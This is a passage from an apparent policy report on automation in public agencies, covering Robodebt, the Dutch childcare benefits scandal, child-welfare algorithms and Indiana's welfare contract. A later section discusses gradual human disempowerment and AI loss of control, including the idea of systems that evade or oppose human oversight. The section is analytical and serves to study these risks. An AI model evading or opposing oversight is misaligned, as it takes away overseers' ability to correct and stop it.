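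Koops's work on function creep helps explain why an agency may never debate the wider use. A change of purpose can look like a series of small, equal steps, although at some point the system has become something different. The benefits office might use its summaries to put claims in order, then to choose files for a second reading, and finally to choose people for a fraud investigation. Each step uses the same letters and software, but the last turns a service for claimants into a means of investigating them. Koops sees the term "function creep" as a way to call for debate about such changes.

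Arif Kornweitz, writing for the AI Now Institute, objects that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception. Kornweitz considers it normal for algorithmic systems, because the ability to add functions is one of their main features. If Kornweitz is right, an agency should expect pressure for wider use from the day it buys a tool, and should decide then who may approve new uses.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. It lists seven problems with such systems. One that bears directly on the spread of tools is that the people a tool is used on often differ from the people whose data it was trained on. A risk assessment developed on a small sample of defendants in Ohio is now used across the United States. Another, the Public Safety Assessment,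 draws on 1.5 million cases, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in its data, and they detain too many people as a result.

They also argue that people can challenge a prediction only if they can see the data behind it, understand how the model used that data and get someone to review the result. Providing this takes much of the staff time that the tool was supposed to save. Making errors easier to challenge therefore raises *q* and reduces *g*, which gives an agency two reasons not to do it.

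Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before an agency uses it, so that the public does not have to prove harm afterwards. They apply this only to predictions about individuals, so it does not automatically cover software that follows written benefit rules or summarizes letters. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. A defender of faster decisions could argue that this exception applies to an office where people wait for years.

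### Evidence from child welfare and Indiana

Some of the closest observations of algorithmic tools in use come from American child-welfare agencies. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), an eight-month study of one midwestern agency, found four algorithms in daily use. It describes growing caseloads as one reason policymakers turned to such tools. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives other reasons as well, including grants for new data systems and public anger over both child deaths and unnecessary removals.

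In a two-year study of a Wisconsin agency, Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and held 20 interviews. Staff used CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), a questionnaire with 104 items about a child's behavior and needs. Its designers meant it to help professionals discuss a case and plan care, but an algorithm now used answers to the unchanged questionnaire to recommend mental health services, select one of five levels of foster care and calculate payments to foster parents.

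Once payments depended on the answers, people had reason to change them. Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs because the basic payment was low and they feared losing good foster homes. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores. Payments fell when a child improved, so foster parents lost money when they helped. Staff also altered scores to match whichever home had space. Some children went to services they did not need, and the records no longer reliably showed how the children were doing.

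Here the damage came from changing the tool's inputs rather than from failing to check its outputs, which is what critics usually describe. It may also be harder to reverse, because if the agency later tests the tool against its own records, those records will contain scores that staff adjusted to get a particular result.

Scores from such questionnaires can also look more useful for prediction than they are. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) trained models on agency records to predict whether children would return to their parents. The most accurate model that used only questionnaire scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified just 16.7% of the cases in which children did not go home. Overall accuracy can be high simply because one outcome is common. If 80% of children return, a model that predicts a return for every child is right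 80% of the time but identifies none of the children who don't return. The researchers built this model to test the scores, not for an agency to use. A court's decision to return a child is also only a rough guide to whether the child is safe.

The Wisconsin agency had more success with 7ei, a tool that tracks how a family is doing in seven areas related to trauma. The agency trained its staff, brought in clinical supervisors and held special meetings to discuss the scores. Most of the staff interviewed valued the tool, and Saxena and Guha credit it with better outcomes in some cases. The agency's experience shows that a busy institution can use a tool carefully, but the agency did so by spending more staff time on each family.

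In the late 2000s Indiana handed much of its welfare eligibility work to a coalition of technology companies under a $1.4 billion contract and automated many of the decisions. Application denials rose by 54%, a figure Raji and colleagues take from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. They report that the size of the contract made the governor unwilling to abandon the system. Wang and colleagues note that the system used hand-coded rules rather than machine learning.

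The rise in denials is alarming, but it does not measure how many were wrong. It may also partly reflect more applications. If applications had grown by 20%, for example, a 54% rise in denials would mean that the share refused had risen by about 28%. The state privatized and automated the work at the same time, so the figure cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the contract. It also does not establish that a backlog was the cause, and the governor's reluctance to give up an expensive project is a different kind of pressure from a backlog.

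### Scandals and quiet successes

Defenders of automation can fairly object that this evidence consists largely of disasters. Reporters investigate failures like Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, but rarely write about tools that work reliably for years. Raji and colleagues drew their 283 cases from a database of incidents and controversies, and kept only those in which a technological failure had caused harm. Their work shows many ways a tool can fail without measuring how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples of predictive systems and chose eight for their importance and wide use. Only two of the eight, a pretrial assessment and a child-welfare tool, clearly concern decisions by courts or government agencies.

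Selective reporting can make failures look much more common than they are. Suppose governments use 1,000 tools and 50 of them fail badly. If the press reports 60% of the failures and 2% of the successes, its coverage will include 30 failures and 19 successes. Readers might conclude that most tools fail badly, when only 5% do.

But critics reasonably reply that if overloaded agencies stop looking for errors, many failures will also go unreported, and some apparent successes will be tools that nobody has checked. A tool may draw few complaints because it works well or because the people it harmed don't know what happened. More news reports won't show which is more common.

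To draw a fair sample, researchers would select tools at random from a complete list, including tools that agencies had dropped. For each one, they would need to know what the agency originally tested, how staff use the tool now and whether anyone tested the changes. Independent reviewers would then decide a random set of cases again, including those of refused claimants who never appealed, without seeing the tool's output. With 100 tools, researchers could estimate the share whose use had been extended without testing to within about ten percentage points.

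Researchers would also have to compare agencies with long queues to similar agencies without them to learn whether backlogs cause untested extensions. Fifty tools in each group would be enough to detect a large difference, such as untested extensions of 60% of the tools in one group and 30% in the other, but could easily miss a smaller one. The researchers would also need to record savings targets and fraud campaigns, because the causes of a long queue may well leave an agency short of money too.

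Existing surveys supply some of this evidence, though the OECD's collection of government uses is not a representative sample. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, which Saxena and Guha cite, found that 26 states had considered predictive tools in child welfare and 11 were using them. The survey indicates how widely agencies had adopted the tools, but not how well they worked. VA's inventory of 367 uses would be a practical source for a random sample if researchers could also see the case files.

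## The argument that policy rather than technology did the harm in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Critics of automated government cite two failures most often. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The Dutch tax authority drove tens of thousands of parents into debt over small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims, and sometimes when they had made no mistake.

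Some people accept all of this but think critics draw the wrong lesson from it. They point out that the software was simple and that officials chose what it should do. In their view, the harm came from unlawful or merciless rules, from governments that wanted to save money or reduce fraud, and from senior people who ignored warnings. They argue that better testing would not have helped much, because a flawless program would have applied the same bad rule.

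The official response to Robodebt gives this view a good deal of support. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Nineteen concern budget proposals and the work of government lawyers, and only two deal mainly with automated decisions. The Australian Government held the previous government's ministers ultimately responsible, although their political opponents could be expected to do so.

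### Averaging a year's income

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records were less detailed, because employers reported only a total for the year or for a stated period of work. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink program, compared these totals with the earnings that recipients had declared. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, put the number of discrepancies at roughly 300,000 a year. Officials investigated about 20,000 of them, choosing those with the highest risk. (Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.)

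A discrepancy did not prove that anyone had been overpaid, so an official would ask the person for payslips and, if necessary, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Long before Robodebt, officials also used income averaging, which spreads annual earnings evenly over the period. But Meers, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that officials could use it only after trying every other way to find the real figures.

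Suppose someone earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Suppose also, to keep the rule simple, that every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight cuts that fortnight's benefit by 50 cents. This person earned nothing while on benefit and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and so cuts the benefit for each of the last 13 by

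0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175.

Over 13 fortnights, this produces a false debt of A$2,275. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt often added, the demand would be for A$2,502.50.

If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each working fortnight and nothing in the others, and there would have been no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year as the period of employment.

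Averaging can also favor the recipient. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$1,000 every other fortnight should lose A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. Under averaging, they lose only A$175 in each of 26 fortnights, or A$4,550. Glenn found that averaging helped some people and overstated other people's debts. It was most dangerous for people who moved between work and benefits, the people unemployment benefits exist to help.

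The department had signs of the problem before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cites an internal analysis from November 2014 in which averaging produced a debt in 94% of cases for one year. When officials investigated the highest-risk files by hand, they found no debt in about 20%. The two groups of cases differ, but one would expect debts to be more common in the highest-risk files, not less. A planning document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%.

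### What Robodebt changed

In the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Holmes lists five differences from the earlier practice. The department now treated the tax office's figure as enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. It expected recipients to find the evidence themselves, and it applied averaging automatically when they did not. It tried to remove its staff from the process. It went back over several years at once, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

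Robodebt extended averaging to new cases, with a new procedure and harsher consequences. Officials had used averaging when a careful search found no better evidence. Robodebt used it when someone didn't answer a letter, which could happen because the person had moved house. In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, so at that rate it could expect about 470,000 people not to respond.

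The department could have tested averaging fairly easily by running it on a thousand files for which officials had already obtained real payslips and comparing the results. Instead it launched the online system nationally in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot.

The software also had faults. According to the overview in barnoldlaw, it sometimes deleted declared income, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens with users. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online. These failures made life much worse for recipients, but fixing all of them would have left the false A$2,275 debt in place for anyone who did not respond.

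Glenn's 2017 investigation shows how easy it is to confuse working software with correct decisions. Glenn examined the program's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. The program did follow its rules, but the law required debts to be based on actual fortnightly income, which an annual total does not show.

### How the scheme survived its warnings

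In November 2014 a policy official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging was not consistent with the legislation. The official could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal. In December an in-house lawyer advised that the debts might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that nobody at Social Services thought it necessary to tell Human Services of these conclusions before Christmas.

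Some Human Services staff believed that one section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging and that only policy prevented it. Others had worried about wrong debts, but agreed with the department's lawyers that internal reviews and appeals would address the risk. They were relying on people to appeal, which many never do.

In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March this warning had disappeared. The proposal sent to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The committee approved it on 25 March.

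The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it and reported in 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked sufficient admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. One was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that Morrison failed in his duty to make sure Cabinet knew what the plan involved.

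Public complaints were widespread by January 2017, when the department paused the scheme to make improvements. The scheme soon resumed, and ministers cited Glenn's report as evidence that it was lawful. Tribunal members set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services did not appeal these decisions. It recalculated the individual debts and kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the two departments never had the draft finalized.

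Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. The department avoided a ruling in Masterton's case by recalculating her debt as zero, but it also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who rejected averaging as a basis for debts. In November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and settled Amato's case, with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

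Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and later refunded it. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims. The new settlement includes close relatives and partners who suffered psychiatric illness after such a death.

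A class action brought recipients about A$112 million in 2021. After the Royal Commission made thousands of documents public, their lawyers reopened the case, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000. Deducting the litigation funder's A$35 million from the compensation leaves an average of at most about A$3,500 each. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should start before the end of 2026. According to Beach, people claiming for individual losses may have to wait until July 2028.

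### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim an allowance based on their income and hours of care. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, using the parents' own estimates, and settles the exact amount afterwards, so many honest parents have to repay some of it.

From 2013 the office used a statistical model to score applications by their risk of being incorrect. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family. They had to look for something wrong without knowing what it might be, and payments could stop while they looked.

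The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the benefits office had used nationality data unlawfully in three ways. The office's model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its risk indicators. The office also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them. Finally, staff used nationality when they searched for organized fraud, and in one case suspicions about a group of Ghanaian claimants led them to search for every applicant with that nationality. The authority judged the use of nationality in the model and the fraud searches to be discriminatory as well.

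The office found many of the worst-treated parents through its fraud teams rather than through the model. After television reports in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, the tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies and other intermediaries. If the team suspected an agency, it could treat all the agency's customers as suspects. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the office had stopped the allowances of more than 200 parents who used one agency in Eindhoven. Parents who objected waited far longer for a decision than the law allowed.

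The debts were large mainly because of an all-or-nothing rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves and be able to prove it. If they couldn't prove the full contribution, the office generally reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents can prove only €1,800 of their €2,000 share. The missing €200 is one-sixtieth of the costs, so a proportional rule would reclaim one-sixtieth of the allowance, or about €167. The all-or-nothing rule reclaims the full €10,000, which is 50 times the missing amount.

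The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it in October 2019. The office also labeled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care, though the count does not show how many placements the debts caused.

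A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the government, parliament and the courts had all contributed to breaches of basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), examined fraud policy more broadly and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

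Parents whom the government recognizes as victims receive at least €30,000, have many of their debts cancelled and can claim further losses. Nearly 70,000 people applied before registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognized roughly 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses, so the compensation scheme had created a large backlog of its own.

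### Separating the model from the rule

It is hard to say how many Dutch families suffered because of a risk score. The redress scheme covers benefits back to 2005, eight years before the model came into use, and the fraud teams selected whole groups of parents without using it. A high score led only to a review, and the outcome then depended on officials and the law.

But the model did affect who faced that law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office reviews 2% of Dutch applicants and 4% of otherwise identical applicants of another nationality, all missing proof of €200. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the average loss is €200 per Dutch applicant and €400 per non-Dutch applicant. A proportional rule would reduce these losses to about €3 and €7. Removing nationality from the model would halve the non-Dutch group's loss, while changing the rule would cut both groups' losses by more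 than 98%.

In this example, the rule determines nearly all of the harm, and the model determines how unequally it is distributed. The same seems to be true of the real scandal, although people there also discriminated without the model's help. Amnesty is right to treat the discrimination as a serious harm in itself, because a family singled out for its nationality is wronged even if the review finds nothing.

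Robodebt has no comparable split, because its software contained the unlawful rule. It used no statistical model to decide whom to suspect, and anyone could check its averaging with a calculator. Its faulty screens and missing phone number probably stopped some people from correcting their debts. But they faced false debts only because the government had decided to presume they owed money.

### Whether backlogs drove either case

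A backlog of people waiting for decisions explains neither Robodebt nor the Dutch benefits scandal. Australians were not waiting for decisions about possible overpayments from five years earlier, and Dutch parents were receiving their allowances in advance.

Documents clearly show that an enforcement backlog played a part in Robodebt. In October 2014 a Human Services manager described a meeting with Social Services about possible budget measures, where they had discussed "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Ten days later a colleague counted 866,857 unexamined matches from three financial years. In November another manager wrote that the latest year had produced matches for 260,000 people, while the department could review about 30,000. At that rate, the department would have needed about 29 years to clear the 866,857 matches, even if no new ones had arrived.

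But this backlog existed partly because the department had become able to store its matches from 2010–11 onwards. No law required it to pursue them all. Holmes also pointed out that the 20,000 or so files reviewed for each of those years had probably already yielded most of the money. Some of the remaining debts may not have been worth pursuing because they were smaller than the cost of recovering them.

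Savings were part of the plan almost as early. The October meeting was about the budget, and in November Withnell expected the measure to save nearly A$1 billion over four years. Both came before Morrison became social services minister on 23 December and, a week later, asked Human Services for ways to protect the welfare system from fraud and error. In a January 2015 draft, the estimate rose to A$1.2 billion, which was expected to more than pay for all the other proposals. The government eventually expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

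| Possible cause | Robodebt | Dutch benefits scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting backlog | No sign of one | No sign of one behind the model; long waits came later |
| Enforcement backlog | Strong evidence in emails and drafts from 2014 | Some: officials could check only part of the applications |
| Savings target | Strong evidence in the same papers and the 2015 budget | Amnesty found that fraud checks had to recover their own cost |
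| Fraud campaign | Shaped the plan and its presentation | Strong evidence after the Bulgarian case in 2013 |

In Robodebt, the enforcement backlog and the savings target were hard to separate because the same matches supplied both. To reduce the backlog alone, the department could have hired more staff, sampled the files or dropped the old ones. Those options would have cost too much or brought in too little money to deliver the promised savings. Officials had a backlog to automate, but the savings target best explains why they gave up checking it properly.

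The minister's language probably mattered too. In January 2015 Morrison spoke publicly of being a strong "welfare cop on the beat". In passages that Beach quotes, Holmes found that senior officials knew of the drive for savings and that a sense of pressure spread down through management. But compliance staff had been working on automatic averaging since early 2014, so this pressure added to the push for an existing idea.

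The evidence that a backlog contributed is weaker in the Dutch case. A shortage of reviewers explains why officials wanted scores to choose which applications to check, but not why they adopted the all-or-nothing rule or treated an agency's customers as a group of suspects. Politicians had demanded a crackdown after the Bulgarian case, and Amnesty argues that the need to recover costs gave officials a reason to claim money whether or not a parent had committed fraud. The fraud campaign therefore explains more of the harm than the shortage does. Only Robodebt provides good evidence that an enforcement backlog can help push an agency into careless automation, and neither case supports a general claim that long queues of claimants do so.

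### What automation still added

Anyone who blames policy rather than technology still has to explain why averaging caused so few complaints for decades. Officials had used it by hand since long before 2015, sometimes wrongly, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that it had apparently led to few overestimates and few, if any, complaints. Officials rarely used it because they had to exhaust other sources first, and the amount of work this took also limited the damage that a bad rule could do.

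Glenn's figures make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the rule change from those of the software. From July 2015, officials applied the new approach by hand while the department built the online system.

| Period | What happened when the figures did not match | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Officials sought payslips and employers' records | About 20,000 a year |
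| From July 2015, before the online system | Officials relied on tax data unless the person disproved it | About 100,000 |
| Plan for 2016–17 | Software did the same, with as little staff time as possible | About 783,000 |

The rule change multiplied the number of reviews by five in about a year. The software was then supposed to multiply that number by nearly eight. These multiples are rough, because the department may have assigned more staff to the work in 2015 and the second multiple relies on a planned figure. But they suggest that the policy would have done serious harm without automation, and that automation made far more harm possible.

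The two changes also depended on each other. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged data fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because it spared officials from collecting fortnightly records. A program that required real payslips would have stalled whenever someone did not reply. Once the department dropped that requirement, it could send letters without having staff ready to handle the replies. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

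By 27 January 2017, less than five months after the national launch, the online system had issued debts based on averaging to 99,404 people. Officials working at the old pace would have needed nearly five years just to open that many files. Some officials would presumably have noticed people with no earnings in the relevant fortnights, and tribunals would have had time to rule on the first cases before most of the others began.

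Automation saved the department far less than promised. Recipients had so much trouble with the online system that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer their questions. The software created debts easily, but resolving them still required staff to listen to recipients.

Robodebt's records probably made it easier to find the people whom the government owed refunds, which gives some support to the earlier argument that an agency can correct an automated mistake for everyone at once. But the government didn't announce the refunds until May 2020, almost five years after the scheme began, and for much of that time officials had good reason to know that the rule was unlawful. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the old manual process would have opened about 87,000 files, some of which would have involved no debt. Robodebt reached about five times as many people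 before the courts stopped it.

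## The argument that institutions are gradually losing human control

Australian officials averaged people's incomes by hand for decades and apparently did little harm, mainly because the checks they had to make first took so much work. Some AI researchers think this kind of accidental protection exists throughout government. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that each task handed to software weakens that tie slightly. In their view, this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power.

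Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the economy, culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They fear that humans could permanently lose influence over all three, possibly ending in extinction. A benefits office using a summarizing tool is far from that outcome. But courts and agencies are a reasonable place to check whether the early steps of the argument hold, because they already delegate parts of their decisions and keep records of what happens.

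### From dependence to disempowerment

The argument begins with the premise that institutions broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions run by humans have also produced horrors. The premise is plausible for courts and agencies if one doesn't expect too much of human staff. The human judges on the Dutch Council of State, for example, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years.

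People keep institutions in line through votes, laws and appeals. Kulveit and colleagues think people also do so through their labor, which is harder to notice because no state has ever done without it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and officials can question an order or refuse it. They compare automated states to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes the related claim that officials can carry out legislation faithfully and keep government stable only if they can act as moral agents.

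The comparison with oil states does not fit a welfare office very well. Claimants do not do the office's work, so its need for labor protects them only if its staff take their side. Some staff do, but Robodebt went ahead despite their warnings.

On this argument, people lose influence over an institution when it needs fewer of them. An agency with 1,000 caseworkers has 1,000 people who might notice that a rule is hurting someone and complain to a manager, a union or a journalist. If 20 engineers and a help desk replace them, far fewer people see the cases. Formal oversight may suffer too, because a committee can question an official about a decision but may need more AI to review a complex system. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a state run this way could have less petty corruption and better services. They call this milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which citizens still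 vote and may live well but have less and less effect on what the state does.

The argument's next premise is that AI will act on an institution's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Robodebt supports this fairly well, because even primitive software let the department pursue its savings target on a scale its staff could not have managed.

Institutions also affect one another. If a faster agency sends more appeals to a tribunal, the tribunal may need its own AI tool to keep up. A court that is supposed to check an agency's software could then depend on similar software with similar blind spots. Kulveit and colleagues expect such pressures to spread between the economy, culture and the state, so that people cannot rely on one to correct the others.

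The last step, from weaker influence to permanent disempowerment, is much larger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence; dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control is not enough. No single agency's experience could demonstrate such a loss, so evidence from courts and welfare offices can only support or weaken the earlier premises.

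The argument also relies on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who refuse to replace people with AI to lose out to those who do. This is more plausible for companies than for a welfare office, which has no rival that could take its claimants. The paper gives governments other reasons to automate, including lower costs and less dependence on officials who act on their own convictions. A backlog could add to this pressure by making time spent on human judgment look like a delay.

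*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Applying them to public agencies also requires assuming that the agencies will keep adopting the technology, even though government software projects often run late or fail.

### Loss of control without a rebellious machine

Warnings about losing control of AI often concern a system that escapes its operators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), for example, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

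The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains that active loss involves systems that evade or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or strong trust in the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A backlog could contribute to passive loss even if an AI tool did exactly what its users asked.

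*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a sequence that staff in overloaded offices may recognize. Institutions start to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more of it to AI. People then lose the skills they no longer use and eventually cannot challenge the AI's results. The paper is about an imagined government around 2049, with AI far more capable than what a benefits office uses today, so it offers a hypothesis about today's offices rather than evidence.

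*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) applies the idea to government administration, arguing that ministers can keep their formal authority while real control passes to the systems that draft documents and determine what information ministers see. Using Robodebt as its example, the paper claims that automation shielded the Cabinet from the effects of its policy, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner.

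Robodebt doesn't fit this account very well. Human officials left income averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, and ministers defended the scheme despite public complaints. The government was able to find out what was happening but took years to act.

There is little evidence of passive loss of human control in real agencies. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that basic measurement problems are unsolved, including how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement of human influence.

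### How a backlog could make a tool hard to remove

The invented benefits office shows how dependence might develop without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Its 100 officials each decide 10 cases a week, while 1,050 cases arrive. If a tool raises each official's output to 15 cases, the office can decide 1,500 a week, and the queue eventually disappears. The finance ministry notices that 70 officials would be enough to keep up with new cases, so the office leaves 30 posts empty as people retire.

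A few years later, auditors find a serious fault in the tool. Without it, 70 officials can decide only 700 cases a week, and the queue grows by 350 a week, compared with 50 before the office bought the tool. If it takes a year to hire and train replacements, 18,200 people will be waiting by the time the new officials start. The number could be higher, because officials who have worked from summaries for years may be slow at reading full files.

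In general, suppose *a* cases arrive each week and an official decides *r* cases without the tool and *s* with it. If the office has cut its staff to the minimum it needs with the tool, switching the tool off makes the queue grow each week by

*a* × (1 − *r*/*s*).

Losing a tool that makes officials 50% faster therefore leaves a third of new cases undecided, and losing one that doubles their speed leaves half. This makes more useful tools harder to give up. But if the office had kept all 100 officials, the queue would go back to growing by only 50 cases a week, so the staff cuts cause most of the dependence in this example.

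The same process could make extensions hard to reverse. An office might start by using the tool on back and joint claims, add depression, and then let officials stop reading the full file. A manager could defend each step by pointing to the people still waiting. After each step, the office would set staffing and deadlines assuming the tool would stay, so reversing it would look like a decision to make people wait longer.

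This argument applies mainly to backlogs in which people are waiting for a service. An agency can usually stop using an enforcement tool without interrupting a service people need. When Australia stopped raising debts based only on averaged income in 2019, it gave up expected revenue, but nobody had to wait longer for a benefit. Tools that reduce waits are better justified because people depend on the service, but an agency may find them harder to withdraw for the same reason.

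### Four tests of control

Whether an institution has lost control is too vague a question to settle with an audit or a court record. The four tests below make it more specific. This report uses them to interpret the evidence about courts and agencies, but they are not an established standard, and Kulveit and colleagues do not propose them.

| Test | What officials and legislatures must be able to do | A fact that would show failure |
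|---|---|---|
| Know | Find out which cases a system affects, what it does and how often it errs | The agency cannot list the decisions that a tool influenced last year |
| Correct | Put a single wrong decision right in time to help the person | A reviewer agrees that a decision is wrong but has no power to alter it |
| Change | Alter the rules that the system applies to future cases | Parliament amends a benefit rule, but months later the agency still cannot get the system to apply it |
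| Stop | Switch the system off and still do the work | A court orders the agency to stop using a tool, and it cannot decide urgent claims without it |

An institution can pass some tests and fail others. For example, VA's incomplete account of its automation to Congress is relevant to the first test but is little evidence of whether VA could switch its tools off. Idaho hearing officers who felt unable to question the disability formula came close to failing the second test.

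New Zealand's winter payment might fail the fourth test, since granting it by hand would take so much staff time. That may be acceptable, because the rule is simple and officials can easily check it. Most offices would also struggle without electricity or email. Dependence on a tool is more worrying when the institution also cannot understand or change the tool.

The tests measure whether an institution is able to use its controls, so they can miss that it is unwilling to. In Robodebt, the department could have changed the rule long before it agreed to. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about this, because a state that depends less on its people has less reason to use the controls it still has. It therefore helps to ask, for each test, whether anyone has used the power recently and what happened when they did.

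Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, advise organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping enough expertise and institutional knowledge. The hypothetical office could test this by switching off its tool for one week each year and counting how many cases its staff decide. With 70 officials, it would decide about 350 fewer cases that week, a fairly small loss for finding out whether it could cope with a longer interruption.

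### The case that control is moving rather than disappearing

Critics of the gradual-loss argument can point out that public agencies went through a similar change long ago. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the handling of Dutch student grants and traffic fines passed from officials to computers over several decades.

Officials once had great freedom in awarding grants. They knew many of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. One official gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for university.

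In the mid-1960s, the grants office began to use computers to store information and print decisions. The growing number of applicants created pressure to automate further, and so did the technology, because automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law fixed the rules in detail, and from then on clerks typed in forms and the computer decided the applications. A person reviewed an application only if the student objected.

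Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the car and a computer sent the owner a fixed fine. The law and the collection agency no longer allowed for missing signs. At first the agency did not print its phone number on the penalty notice, and Robodebt's designers later made much the same choice.

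Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had moved to the people who design the systems. When a law is vague, a designer must define its terms before a computer can apply it, and that definition then affects everyone. They wanted hardship clauses for unusual cases, public access to the decision rules, and parliamentary review of the designers' choices.

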